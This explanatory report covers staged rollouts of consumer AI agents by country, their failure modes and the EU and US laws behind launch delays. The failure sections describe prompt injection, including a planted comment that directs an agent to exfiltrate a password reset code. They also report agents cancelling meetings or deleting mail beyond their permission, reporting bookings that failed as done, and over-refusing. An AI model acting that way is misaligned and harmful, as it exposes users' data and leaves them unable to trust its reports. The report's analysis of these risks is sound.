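# Staged rollout of consumer AI agents by country, and what limited launches reveal about agent failures

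## What is a staged launch of a consumer AI agent?

A consumer AI agent is an AI product for the general public that carries out tasks in other apps and websites, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An agent can send email, book travel and spend its user's money. Developers rarely release such a product to everyone at once. They prefer a staged rollout, in which they release it to larger groups of users or give it wider powers at each stage. A limited launch is a single stage in which only some countries, subscription plans or invited users have access. OpenAI's Operator (January 2025), Google's Gemini Spark (May 2026) and Meta's Muse (September 2026) all opened first to users in the United States.

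A limited launch caps the number of people an undiscovered fault can affect. It is also the developer's first chance to watch the agent work for the public and deal with real shops and restaurants. How much the developer can learn depends on what agents do and how they fail.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. That covers both a coding assistant inside a bank and an app that orders groceries. A consumer agent is one used by members of the public, who mostly set its permissions themselves, without an IT department.

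### One errand, from instruction to result

Suppose a user types, "Find an Italian restaurant near the office for six of us on Friday, book it, and email the others the details."

The agent first has to look up where the office is, whether Friday evening is free, and who "the others" are. It finds these facts in the user's calendar and email through connectors, which are links that the user authorises between the agent and other services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses the word "connector", but OpenAI now mostly says "apps", and Google says "Connected Apps". Permission to read is separate from permission to act. In Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), for instance, the user chooses whether Muse can only read mail or can also send it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, which range from asking before every use of an app to carrying out all supported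 actions without asking. These settings control only when ChatGPT asks for permission, so a user who wants to withdraw access has to disconnect the account.

The agent then has to book the restaurant. Some booking services have connectors, and Google began adding one for OpenTable to Gemini Spark in July 2026. If there is no connector, the agent opens a browser. The browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* runs on a computer in the cloud, where the agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms even after the user has shut their laptop. If a site requires a password, the agent stops and the user types it into a form hidden from the model. Some sites don't allow agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the reservation service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

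If the agent finds a table, it shows an approval prompt before the last click, asking the user to confirm the booking. OpenAI reserves these prompts for actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment, such as a booking or a payment. The user can decline, allow the action once or, for some connections, allow all such actions from then on. Muse also has a separate program called Sentinel, which checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user.

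The user gets another prompt for the email to the guests. When the agent reports that it has finished, the user can compare its report with the action log, an ordered record of the steps the agent took.

### Where the errand can fail

An agent can fail by misreading the instruction. "The others" might mean five friends or the whole department, and an agent that guesses wrong will invite the wrong people even if it makes every click correctly. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI distinguishes this from execution errors, in which the model understands the task but carries it out wrongly. The two need different fixes, because a clarifying question helps with a misreading but does little when an agent knows the right date and still clicks on Saturday.

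OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of how often the agent took wrong actions. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of email labels removed in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. Sherwood News reported a consequential mistake in 13% of tasks, but OpenAI counted serious ones in only 5%. With only 100 prompts, either rate could be several points off, and the model dates from January 2025. Neither rate is a good guide to the agents of late 2026, though the kinds of error are more likely to still apply.

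Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, a twenty-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. That estimate is too low for an agent that notices some of its own mistakes, as OpenAI said Operator could, but it explains why a product that seems reliable on single clicks can fail on whole tasks.

An invented result is harder to spot. For example, a booking page might time out and the agent still report that the table is reserved, so the user learns of the failure only on arriving at the restaurant. An approval prompt doesn't prevent this, because the booking the user approved was correct. A log helps only if it records what the page showed rather than the agent's summary of it. A milder failure is getting a detail wrong. Operator read text from images of the screen, and in OpenAI's tests it had trouble with random-looking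 strings such as wallet addresses. It might have similar trouble with booking references.

An agent can also go beyond its permission. If the calendar shows a meeting at six on Friday, for example, the agent might cancel it to make room for dinner. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists cancelling events among the things Spark can do, so the connector would allow this, but the user agreed only to the dinner. Axios mentions a real case in which Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted data she wanted to keep.

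An agent can leak personal information even when no one is attacking it. Google warns that Spark may share a user's name, contact details, files and preferences with the websites it visits. In the dinner errand, the agent could enter a guest's allergy in the notes field of a booking form without anyone having asked the guest, though the guest might be glad of it.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, gives an example much like this errand. An agent looking for a restaurant for a group dinner finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site. The Frontier Model Forum says such theft is much more likely when an agent has a "lethal trifecta" of access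 to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The dinner errand requires all three. The agent needs the inbox to identify the guests and must send messages to invite them.

OpenAI tested Operator against 31 prompt injection scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios against the unprotected model and in 23% against the finished one. OpenAI's reviewers considered only one of the successful attacks on the finished model truly concerning. OpenAI had chosen scenarios that worked on earlier versions, so these percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed on the open web. A separate monitor, which pauses the agent when it detects a suspicious screen, caught 99% of another 77 attempts.

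The approval prompt is the main defence against several of these failures. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so roughly one risky action in twelve went ahead without it. Prompts also protect only users who read them. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that some prompts create an "illusion of oversight". Developers therefore have their agents ask less often, so the agents do more on their own.

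### Why a failed action differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot that recommends a closed restaurant wastes a minute of the user's time. Wrong answers can also be serious, and one of OpenAI's examples is a wrong dose of medicine. But someone still has to act on a chatbot's answer before it does any damage, and that person has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent takes the action itself, so the user doesn't get that chance unless a prompt asks them to confirm first.

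Some actions cannot be undone, and others cost money to undo. The user can cancel the restaurant booking, though the restaurant may keep a deposit, but cannot take back an email the guests have read. Developers have built partial remedies. Google gives Spark's users a link for reversing changes in its Workspace apps, and purchases through Muse can qualify for protections from the payment service Link, including a return guarantee, but neither measure retrieves a sent message. Agents also work while their users are away, and Google cautions that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

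An agent's mistakes can also harm people who never used the product. A restaurant might hold a table that stays empty, or a stranger might receive an email meant for a friend. When OpenAI graded the risks of Operator's actions, it considered harm to "the user or others" and how easily the result could be reversed. Those others never accepted the terms of service or saw an approval prompt. They may not know that an agent was involved, in which case they are unlikely to report the problem to the developer.

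### Ways to limit a launch

The most visible limit is which countries can use the agent. Muse is available only in the United States for now. Gemini Spark is available much more widely, but as of July 2026 Google still excluded the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

Developers also restrict launches by subscription plan. OpenAI offered Operator only to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, an approach that *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes as "starting small". Meta gave Muse a free tier, so price excludes few Americans, but users must be at least 18, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Developers can also choose the first users individually. Android Central's *Planning a wedding?* reported that Gemini Spark went to a group of trusted testers before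 any paying subscribers. Access can also depend on the device. Users can reach Spark from a phone, a Mac or the web, but it can control their own browser only in Chrome on a desktop computer.

These limits all determine who has access. Others restrict what the agent may do. Operator refused to make banking transactions or trade shares. It paused on email sites whenever the user stopped watching, and it had the user take over to enter passwords and payment details. A company can loosen such limits without changing who has access. OpenAI tuned the first Operator to err on the side of refusing. After OpenAI moved it to a newer model, o3, needless refusals on the company's test of agent tasks were 13%, down from 30%. Quotas limit the amount of activity. ChatGPT agent allowed most subscribers 40 requests a month, and Spark runs at most 15 tasks at a time.

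Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), a dated log of changes, shows that Google sometimes loosened the two kinds of limit separately. On July 1, it gave existing users a new capability, the OpenTable connector. On July 16, it opened Spark to subscribers of a cheaper plan in the United States. On July 14, it loosened both limits by launching Spark in more countries and letting it edit shared documents, so a rise in failures the following week could have come from either change.

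The difference matters for risk, which Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For an agent this gives a rough formula:

expected harm = users × errands per user × failures per errand × cost per failure

If 10,000 users each give an agent ten errands, it has 100,000 errands to do. At the 5% rate of serious errors in Operator's first test, it would make 5,000 serious errors, or 500 if confirmations prevent nine in ten. Restricting access reduces the number of users, and quotas reduce the number of errands per user, but neither makes the agent safer for someone who already has it. An American subscriber on Operator's first day ran the same risk per errand as they would have in a worldwide launch. To lower that risk, the developer has to improve the agent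 or restrict its actions. A national limit also doesn't keep the consequences within the country, since a user in Ohio can have an agent email someone in Berlin.

### Where the practice comes from

Software companies released products in stages long before AI agents existed. In a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest before expanding access. If the company picks the small group at random and its members have more crashes, the new version is the likely cause. A launch in one country doesn't automatically provide this comparison, because people without access differ from those with it in language, law and habits, and have no earlier version of the agent to use as a baseline. Canary releases also rely on rollback, which means withdrawing a feature or returning users to an earlier version. Rollback stops an agent from sending more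 emails but doesn't undo the ones it has already sent.

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote text and took no actions. It published a small version in February but withheld the largest, fearing that people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It then released bigger versions in steps until the full model came out in November. The stages differed by model size, and anyone in the world could download each version as it appeared. OpenAI could not roll back a release because it had no way to recall downloaded copies.

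GPT-2's staged release was a response only to the danger of harmful users. For Operator, OpenAI sorted the dangers by who might be at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a website that attacks the agent. OpenAI had advised its outside testers to avoid tasks that could do real damage, and it acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases. It gave this as its reason for starting with a small group of users whom it could watch closely.

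## Which agents launched in one country first, and how did they spread?

After their American launches, Operator, Gemini Spark and Muse expanded abroad in different ways. OpenAI extended Operator to Asia, Australia, Brazil and Europe within seven weeks but kept it limited to the company's most expensive plan. Meta gave Muse a free tier and added one country at a time. The table compares these launches with three others, up to early December 2026. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator, dots are OpenAI's always-on assistants, and task mode is a setting that switches Google's Gemini app from chatting to carrying out tasks.

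| Product | First market and plan | Later steps | Days between steps | Places left out | Stated reason for widening access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | US, ChatGPT Pro, Jan 23, 2025 | Feb 21: Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK and others. Mar 13: EEA and Switzerland. July 17: cheaper plans, as ChatGPT agent | 29, 20, 126 | EEA and Switzerland until Mar 13 | Confidence in "safety and usability at scale" (for other plans, not countries) |
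| ChatGPT agent | Pro, Plus and Team, July 17, 2025; first countries unclear | July 24: all Pro, Plus and Team users. Aug 8: Enterprise and Edu. Later: all countries OpenAI supports | 7, 15 | EEA and Switzerland at launch | None found |
| Gemini Spark | Invited testers, then US AI Ultra, May 2026 | July 14: AI Ultra in most other countries. July 16: US AI Pro | 44 to 74, then 2 | EEA, UK, Switzerland, Nigeria (as of July) | None found |
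| Muse | US, free and paid, Sept 8, 2026 | Sept 18: Canada. Oct 23: Japan. Oct 28: Singapore. By early Nov: Mexico. Nov: Australia. Nov 24: UK | 10 (Canada), 35 (Japan), 5 (Singapore), 27 (Singapore to UK) | Continental Europe; India has a waitlist | None found |
| dots | Selected markets outside the EU, Pro and Business Premium, late Sept 2026 | Dec 2: Plus worldwide; EEA, UK and Switzerland | About 9 to 10 weeks | EEA, UK and Switzerland until Dec 2 | None found |
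| Gemini task mode | AI Pro and Ultra, mid-Oct 2026; first countries unclear | Nov 17: free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India | About 5 weeks | All of Europe, for the free version | None found |

### When Muse reached Canada

Accounts differ on which country got Muse second. *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) gives September 8 as the launch date for both the United States and Canada, but Canadian reports from the time rule out that date for Canada. *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (Quintet, 2026) found the app in the American App Store on September 8 but not in the Canadian one. Three days later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said it would come to Canada "very soon" (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada*).

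On September 18, ten days after the American launch, Meta posted on X that Muse had "made it to Canada". *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported the post the same day. September 18 is the right date because Meta's own announcement is better evidence than a summary written six weeks later.

### How long the gaps are

OpenAI launched Operator in the United States first, expanded it to a large group of countries 29 days later, and added the EEA and Switzerland 20 days after that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

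Muse took almost as long just to launch outside North America. Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan* says Japan was its first market there, 45 days after the American launch. Singapore followed within a week. UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico* reports the first launch in Latin America, and Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026) announced the Australian launch in November. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, confirmed the UK launch on November 24. British users had waited 77 days for Muse, compared with 29 for Operator.

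Counting countries can mislead, though, because it ignores how many people in each country can use the agent. Few people pay the $200 a month that ChatGPT Pro cost, but any American adult could try Muse for free. By October 22, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Not all of them will have used it for real errands, but Muse probably still reached more people in two countries than Operator did across several continents.

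Google offered Spark only to American subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, for about two months. Sources differ slightly on when access expanded. Google's log dates the foreign launch to July 14 and the American launch on the cheaper AI Pro plan to July 16. On July 16, Gangwar (2026) reported the foreign launch in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you*, when AI Pro subscribers were still waiting. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, gave July 24 as the start of both. The table follows Google's log, but some subscribers may have received access a week or more after the official date.

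The remaining products launched more broadly at first. OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent for three plans at once, but Plus subscribers had to wait, which BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* attributed to demand. A week later, in a post reproduced in BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*, OpenAI apologised for the delay and said every Pro, Plus and Team user had access. It isn't clear whether the launch was ever limited to one country. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent for Pro, Plus and Team Subscribers* refers to American subscribers, with EEA and Swiss access pending, but OpenAI's release notes listed plans and no countries.

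Google's task mode went from paid to free in about five weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, quotes Google's claim that the free version was for "hundreds of millions of people". At that size, restricting a stage to six countries does little to limit how many people a fault can affect.

### Which places wait longest

The EEA and Switzerland are in the last group in every sequence where the order is known. OpenAI released Operator in the UK three weeks before the EEA in early 2025, but in 2026 UK launches were more often delayed along with those in the EEA and Switzerland. Google excluded the UK from Spark's expansion in July, and OpenAI did not release dots there until December. In June, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes listed Record & Replay, a feature that turns a task the user demonstrates once into a reusable skill, as initially unavailable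 in the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

Muse departs from this pattern, because Meta launched it in the UK without waiting for the EEA. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of December 3, neither Muse nor Claude Duet, a similar assistant that Anthropic released as a research preview on October 21, had reached continental Europe. Muse arrived in the UK eight days before dots did, so Faisal's claim that OpenAI was the first of the three companies to reach European consumers may be right for the EEA but not for Europe as a whole.

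Among non-European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia usually get agents early. All three were in Operator's second group of countries, were among the first to get task mode for free, and had Muse by the end of November.

India's place in the rollout order varies more. It received Operator in the second group and task mode in the first free group, but Muse has not officially launched there. In October, *Meta Muse not available in India* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that some Indian users saw a Muse icon in Instagram, but when they tapped through, they learned that the app was not available in their country. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI could cost up to ₹8,999 in India* later described a waitlist.

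Some people use an agent before it launches in their country. Business Today reports that a user in India can register for Muse through a VPN, which disguises their location, and keep the account after switching the VPN off. They can pay for a subscription with an Indian card, but Muse can't make card payments for them because the necessary links with payment processors don't exist. *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Canadians could also join the waitlist for Muse's Mac app, which was meant for Americans. A developer that sorts failures by the country where users registered could therefore attribute some of them to the wrong country.

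### Whether plans and powers widen too

OpenAI expanded Operator to more countries long before it offered it on a cheaper plan. Plus subscribers, who paid a tenth of the Pro price, waited 175 days, until OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. Pro subscribers in the EEA had gained access four months earlier.

In 2026, developers more often changed several things together. When Google expanded Spark in July, it also added document editing, made the agent over 50% faster and let it process several sources in parallel, according to Gangwar. On December 2, OpenAI brought dots to a cheaper plan and to 32 more countries. It also added a view where users can follow and stop tasks, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Both companies would therefore have difficulty tracing a rise in failures to one change.

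Meta expanded what Muse could do for its first users before launching the agent in Japan. By late September, users could connect Muse to business services such as QuickBooks, Shopify and Stripe, according to Help Net Security's *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (2026). Muse was still available only in the United States and Canada at that point.

The ability to spend money and contact people spread more slowly than the agents themselves. RTTNews mentions ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make purchases with the user's authorisation, only for subscribers in the United States. When Google made task mode free in six countries, it began offering phone calls to businesses only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Sending Gemini instructions by text message requires an American phone number.

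New features can also reach one subscription plan before the others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe an autumn 2026 update that lets several agents work on parts of a task at the same time. OpenAI offered it first to eligible Pro users.

The same agent can also do different things in different countries. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists connectors or partnerships with Trainline, Argos and Ocado. The Australian launch featured the property site Domain and the ticket seller Ticketek, though some connectors arrived only after launch. British users could talk to Muse through WhatsApp immediately, but Mexican users had to wait. The British announcement mentions payment through Link but not the purchase protections that Meta promised Americans.

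These differences limit what a developer can infer from an American launch. When Koh tested Muse in Singapore, it booked a restaurant but couldn't cancel the reservation because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on Chope, a booking platform. Months of reservations through OpenTable in the United States might not have exposed that problem.

### Whether anyone published criteria or results

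None of the three companies appears to have published expansion criteria (conditions set in advance that must be met before the next group gets access) or the failure rate from a completed stage.

The closest thing to a criterion was OpenAI's plan to offer Operator to Plus, Team and Enterprise customers once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale". OpenAI didn't say how it would measure either. The condition applied to subscription plans rather than countries, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI considered Operator ready for Japan in February or Germany in March. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI met the condition, because Plus subscribers eventually received ChatGPT agent, which ran on a newer model.

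Meta's American launch announcement did not name the next countries or give conditions for expansion. Wang promised a Canadian launch three days later, before Meta could have learned much from its American users, so Meta had probably chosen Canada beforehand. It might still have cancelled the expansion if something had gone badly wrong, but the ten-day gap is weak evidence that Muse passed a test.

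The closest thing to a public condition on a rollout stage is a voluntary scheme that Meta agreed to with Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO. The scheme lets the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta also changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA. The ICO's statement doesn't specify how many failures, or what kind, would lead Meta to pause or withdraw Muse. The scheme covers monitoring after the UK launch and sets no standard that the earlier stages had to meet.

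Companies are more willing to publish figures on growth than on failures. The 10 million Muse accounts show how many people might have encountered a failure, but to judge the first stage of the rollout, an outsider would also need to know how many errands the agent ran and how many went wrong.

### Agents that started elsewhere

All six products in the table come from American companies, so we can't tell from them whether developers prefer the United States or start at home. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its phone agent in China in December 2025, as a preview on a ZTE handset. That suggests a preference for the home market, though one launch is not much evidence.

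Developers don't always begin with one country. Faisal reports that dots started in selected markets outside the European Union. Business Today describes Instinct, a San Francisco competitor to Muse that also works through WhatsApp, as available globally with no paid tier. Meta is still adding countries one by one, though Instinct may also have started with fewer.

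## Why does a developer start in one country?

OpenAI, Google and Meta rarely explain why one country gets an agent before another. When OpenAI launched Operator in the United States, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that other countries would have it soon but that Europe would "unfortunately, take a while", as Davies reported in *OpenAI launches first AI agent ‘Operator’*. Altman didn't say why. Most explanations are therefore inferred from which places wait, how long they wait and which features they miss.

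Many observers blame European regulation. In an opinion article, *The EU's DMA*, Markeviciute (2026) describes a growing number of technology companies that delay features in the EU or never release them there. Developers have sometimes blamed regulation too. Meta opened its chatbot, Meta AI, to Americans in autumn 2023, but delayed its European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator asked the company to postpone training its models on EU users' public posts. According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*, the version eventually released in Europe could not create images or answer questions about them, and Meta attributed these gaps to the regulatory climate.

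### What EU law requires of an agent

An agent that reads every incoming email to remind its user about bills and book trips processes personal data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company that decides why and how to process that data, usually the developer, needs one of six legal bases. For the user's own data, it can rely on the user's consent or on its contract with them.

It is harder to find a legal basis for processing the messages of the people who wrote those emails, because they gave no consent and signed no contract. The developer would probably have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in processing the messages and that the senders' interests don't outweigh it. A legitimate interest isn't enough when a message reveals someone's health, religion or sex life, because the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a further exception applies, such as the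 person's explicit consent. Even an email from a dinner guest who mentions an allergy reveals something about their health. The GDPR's exemption for private people reading their own mail doesn't extend to a company that supplies the software.

The developer must also collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. An agent that reads a hotel confirmation to book a taxi can't simply pass the details to an advertising system. Training is a separate purpose too. OpenAI let Operator users opt out of having their data used for training, but in the EU it would also need a legal basis for training on data from users who didn't opt out.

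The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things like a person's preferences, behaviour or movements. An agent does this when it learns which airlines its user likes and when they are usually at home. Profiling is allowed if the developer has a legal basis for it and tells people about it. Stricter rules apply to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan could count as such a decision, but choosing a restaurant is very unlikely to. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the developer has to complete a written assessment before the processing starts, which could be enough to delay a launch.

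The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services, such as an operating system or a social network. If a gatekeeper builds AI into one of those services, its duties under the DMA apply to the AI too, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the user has had a real choice and has agreed.

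Meta is a gatekeeper for Instagram under the EU's Digital Markets Act, so it would have to let a Muse user in Paris keep their Instagram history out of Muse and still get an equivalent, if less personal, service. In 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving Facebook and Instagram users a proper choice of this kind about data used for advertising. Fines under the act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

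The Digital Services Act governs services that carry or publish other people's content. An agent that works privately for one user publishes nothing, so most of the act's rules for platforms probably don't apply to it. They could apply if the developer put the agent inside a social network. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess a new feature's risks before deploying it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on, for example, consumer protection. Instagram is above that threshold, so Meta might need this assessment for a version of Muse built into Instagram but not for a separate app.

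Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Those people probably include a restaurant employee who answers an agent's call. The duty has applied since August 2026, and a developer can meet it with one sentence at the start of the call. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which are harder to add to a plain email. Neither duty seems likely to delay a launch by months.

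### How well these laws explain the delays

The excluded places are a clue to which law matters. OpenAI and Google usually delay launches in the whole EEA and Switzerland, and often in the UK. Switzerland isn't in the EU, so the DMA, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act can't explain why Swiss users wait. Data protection law fits better, because Switzerland and the UK both have laws similar to the GDPR. A simpler possibility is that one team handles the region and doesn't plan separately for Switzerland.

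Countries with similar laws haven't always waited equally long. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet British users got both Operator and Muse before users in the EEA. The regulators may matter more than the wording of the law. Meta could agree a monitoring scheme with the ICO in Britain, but in the EU it has to deal with both the Irish regulator that asked it to postpone training and the Commission, which enforces the DMA.

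Neither the DMA nor Article 50 explains Operator's delay. In January 2025 OpenAI wasn't a gatekeeper, and Article 50 was still eighteen months from taking effect. The delay, which Altman had said would be "a while", lasted 49 days. That is long enough to finish a data protection assessment but probably too short to redesign a product, so GDPR paperwork is the most likely legal cause, although Altman never mentioned it. The DMA is a stronger candidate for Muse. It applies to Meta in the EU but not in Britain. None of these laws explains why Google also left Nigeria out of Spark's expansion.

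### Apple's dispute with the Commission

On June 8, 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that can carry out tasks across apps, and announced that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple blames the DMA, and the dispute concerns a different part of that law, Article 6(7). Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, explains that this article requires gatekeepers to let rival services work with the features of their operating systems on the same terms as their own services.

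In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple says that once Siri AI could read messages, make purchases and operate apps on European iPhones, it would have to let any other assistant do the same. Apple considers direct access too dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or alter files. It designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants the same capabilities. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. Apple's safety argument is therefore about other companies' assistants, and Apple doesn't claim that Siri AI itself needs more testing before Europeans can use it.

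The Commission replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had failed to develop a way to open the iPhone that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption. Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports that he ruled out an exemption because rival agents would not "have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users". The European Commission also says on its own page that Article 6(7) doesn't stop gatekeepers from introducing products and that they alone decide whether to do so.

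The two accounts are largely compatible. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI if it meets a condition, and a company that ignores the condition risks a very large fine. The accounts differ on whether Apple could have met the condition safely and on time, which outsiders can't settle without examining the intermediary. The "exemption" that Regnier described and the 18-month plan that Apple described may be the same request. During those months Siri AI would presumably have had powers that its rivals lacked, and the Commission was unwilling to allow that head start.

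Siri AI was still due to reach EU users on Macs and the Vision Pro headset because, as Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe*, the DMA's gatekeeper rules don't cover those systems. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, and the users speak the same languages, so the DMA is by far the best explanation for Apple's decision. That doesn't show that Apple's fears are justified. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds the security argument a little hollow, since Apple is releasing Siri AI on a computer where other companies' software already has much freer access. Apple could answer that people keep more of their private lives on their phones.

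Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In mid-August, Apple still had no timetable for the iPhone.

The same article applies to Google's Android. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must open Android to competing assistants by 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* questions whether the Commission has the capacity to supervise the result. In the United States, an American gatekeeper can launch an agent that is deeply integrated into a phone without first opening the system to competitors.

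### Why Gemini can't make calls in five states

State law may divide the American market in a similar way. When Google let Gemini phone businesses in November 2026, it excluded users in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google gives no reason in the wording that Rijo quotes. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* had already reported the same five exceptions in July 2025, when Google Search began phoning local businesses to ask about prices and availability.

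Google had left out the same five states in 2019, when it expanded Duplex, a service that phoned restaurants to book tables, to 43 states. It also left out Kentucky and Texas. Android Police's *Google Duplex expands to 43 US states, coming to non-Pixel devices soon* (2019) reports that Texas was added within weeks. TechYes' *Google duplex reservations expand 43 us states iphone disclosure laws* discusses laws on recording calls and includes a statement, apparently from Google, about wanting to "carefully respect local/state laws". It names no statute.

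Laws on automated calls are probably a better explanation than recording laws for the five states where Google's agents don't make calls. Indiana and Minnesota, for example, restrict calls from equipment that dials numbers and plays a recorded or synthesised voice. Other states have comparable laws, however, and Google hasn't tied its list to any of them. Recording laws don't match the list well. Montana generally requires everyone on a call to know about a recording, but the other four states require only one party's consent. Google's agents also make calls in California, which requires everyone's consent.

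Duplex's history also complicates a purely legal explanation. TechYes' *Google’s AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states* reported that by April 2021 Duplex worked in every state except Louisiana, so Google was once willing to call from four of the five states it now excludes. A legal cause is still plausible, because Google's lawyers may have changed their reading of the statutes or may see a difference between booking a table and phoning any business with any question, but it is undocumented.

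### What a developer has to rebuild abroad

An agent is more useful where it has partners, and few partners operate everywhere. OpenAI named seven companies it worked with on Operator, all of them American. Meta announced a largely different set of partners, listed by Koh, for Muse's launch in Singapore. The table compares the two sets by errand and adds Link, the American company Stripe's payment service, which Muse uses in the United States.

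| Errand | Partners in the United States | Partners in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping and food | Instacart, DoorDash | Shopee, Lazada |
| Rides | Uber | Grab |
| Travel | Priceline | Singapore Airlines, Agoda, Klook, Trip.com |
| Restaurant tables | OpenTable | None named |
| Payment | Link | Grab, ShopBack |

Each new partner means a commercial agreement, a login process and a set of actions for the developer to test. An agent that can order from Instacart can't necessarily handle vouchers or returns on Shopee.

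An agent that makes purchases must also comply with payment law. In the EEA and the UK, a customer usually has to prove their identity in two ways before an online payment, for instance with a password and a phone. An agent can't easily meet that requirement while its user is asleep, unless an exception applies. Google's approach for Gemini is to pay with tokens from Visa and Mastercard, which replace the real card number so that the shop never sees it. Banks and merchants in each country still have to accept payments that an agent makes.

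Partners seem to affect how much an agent can do in a country more than whether the developer launches it there. Meta launched Muse in Singapore before users could connect it to the local apps. Those connections came "progressively" after the launch, and until then Muse could use its browser to search for deals and reserve tables. Starting at home doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak all block outside agents.

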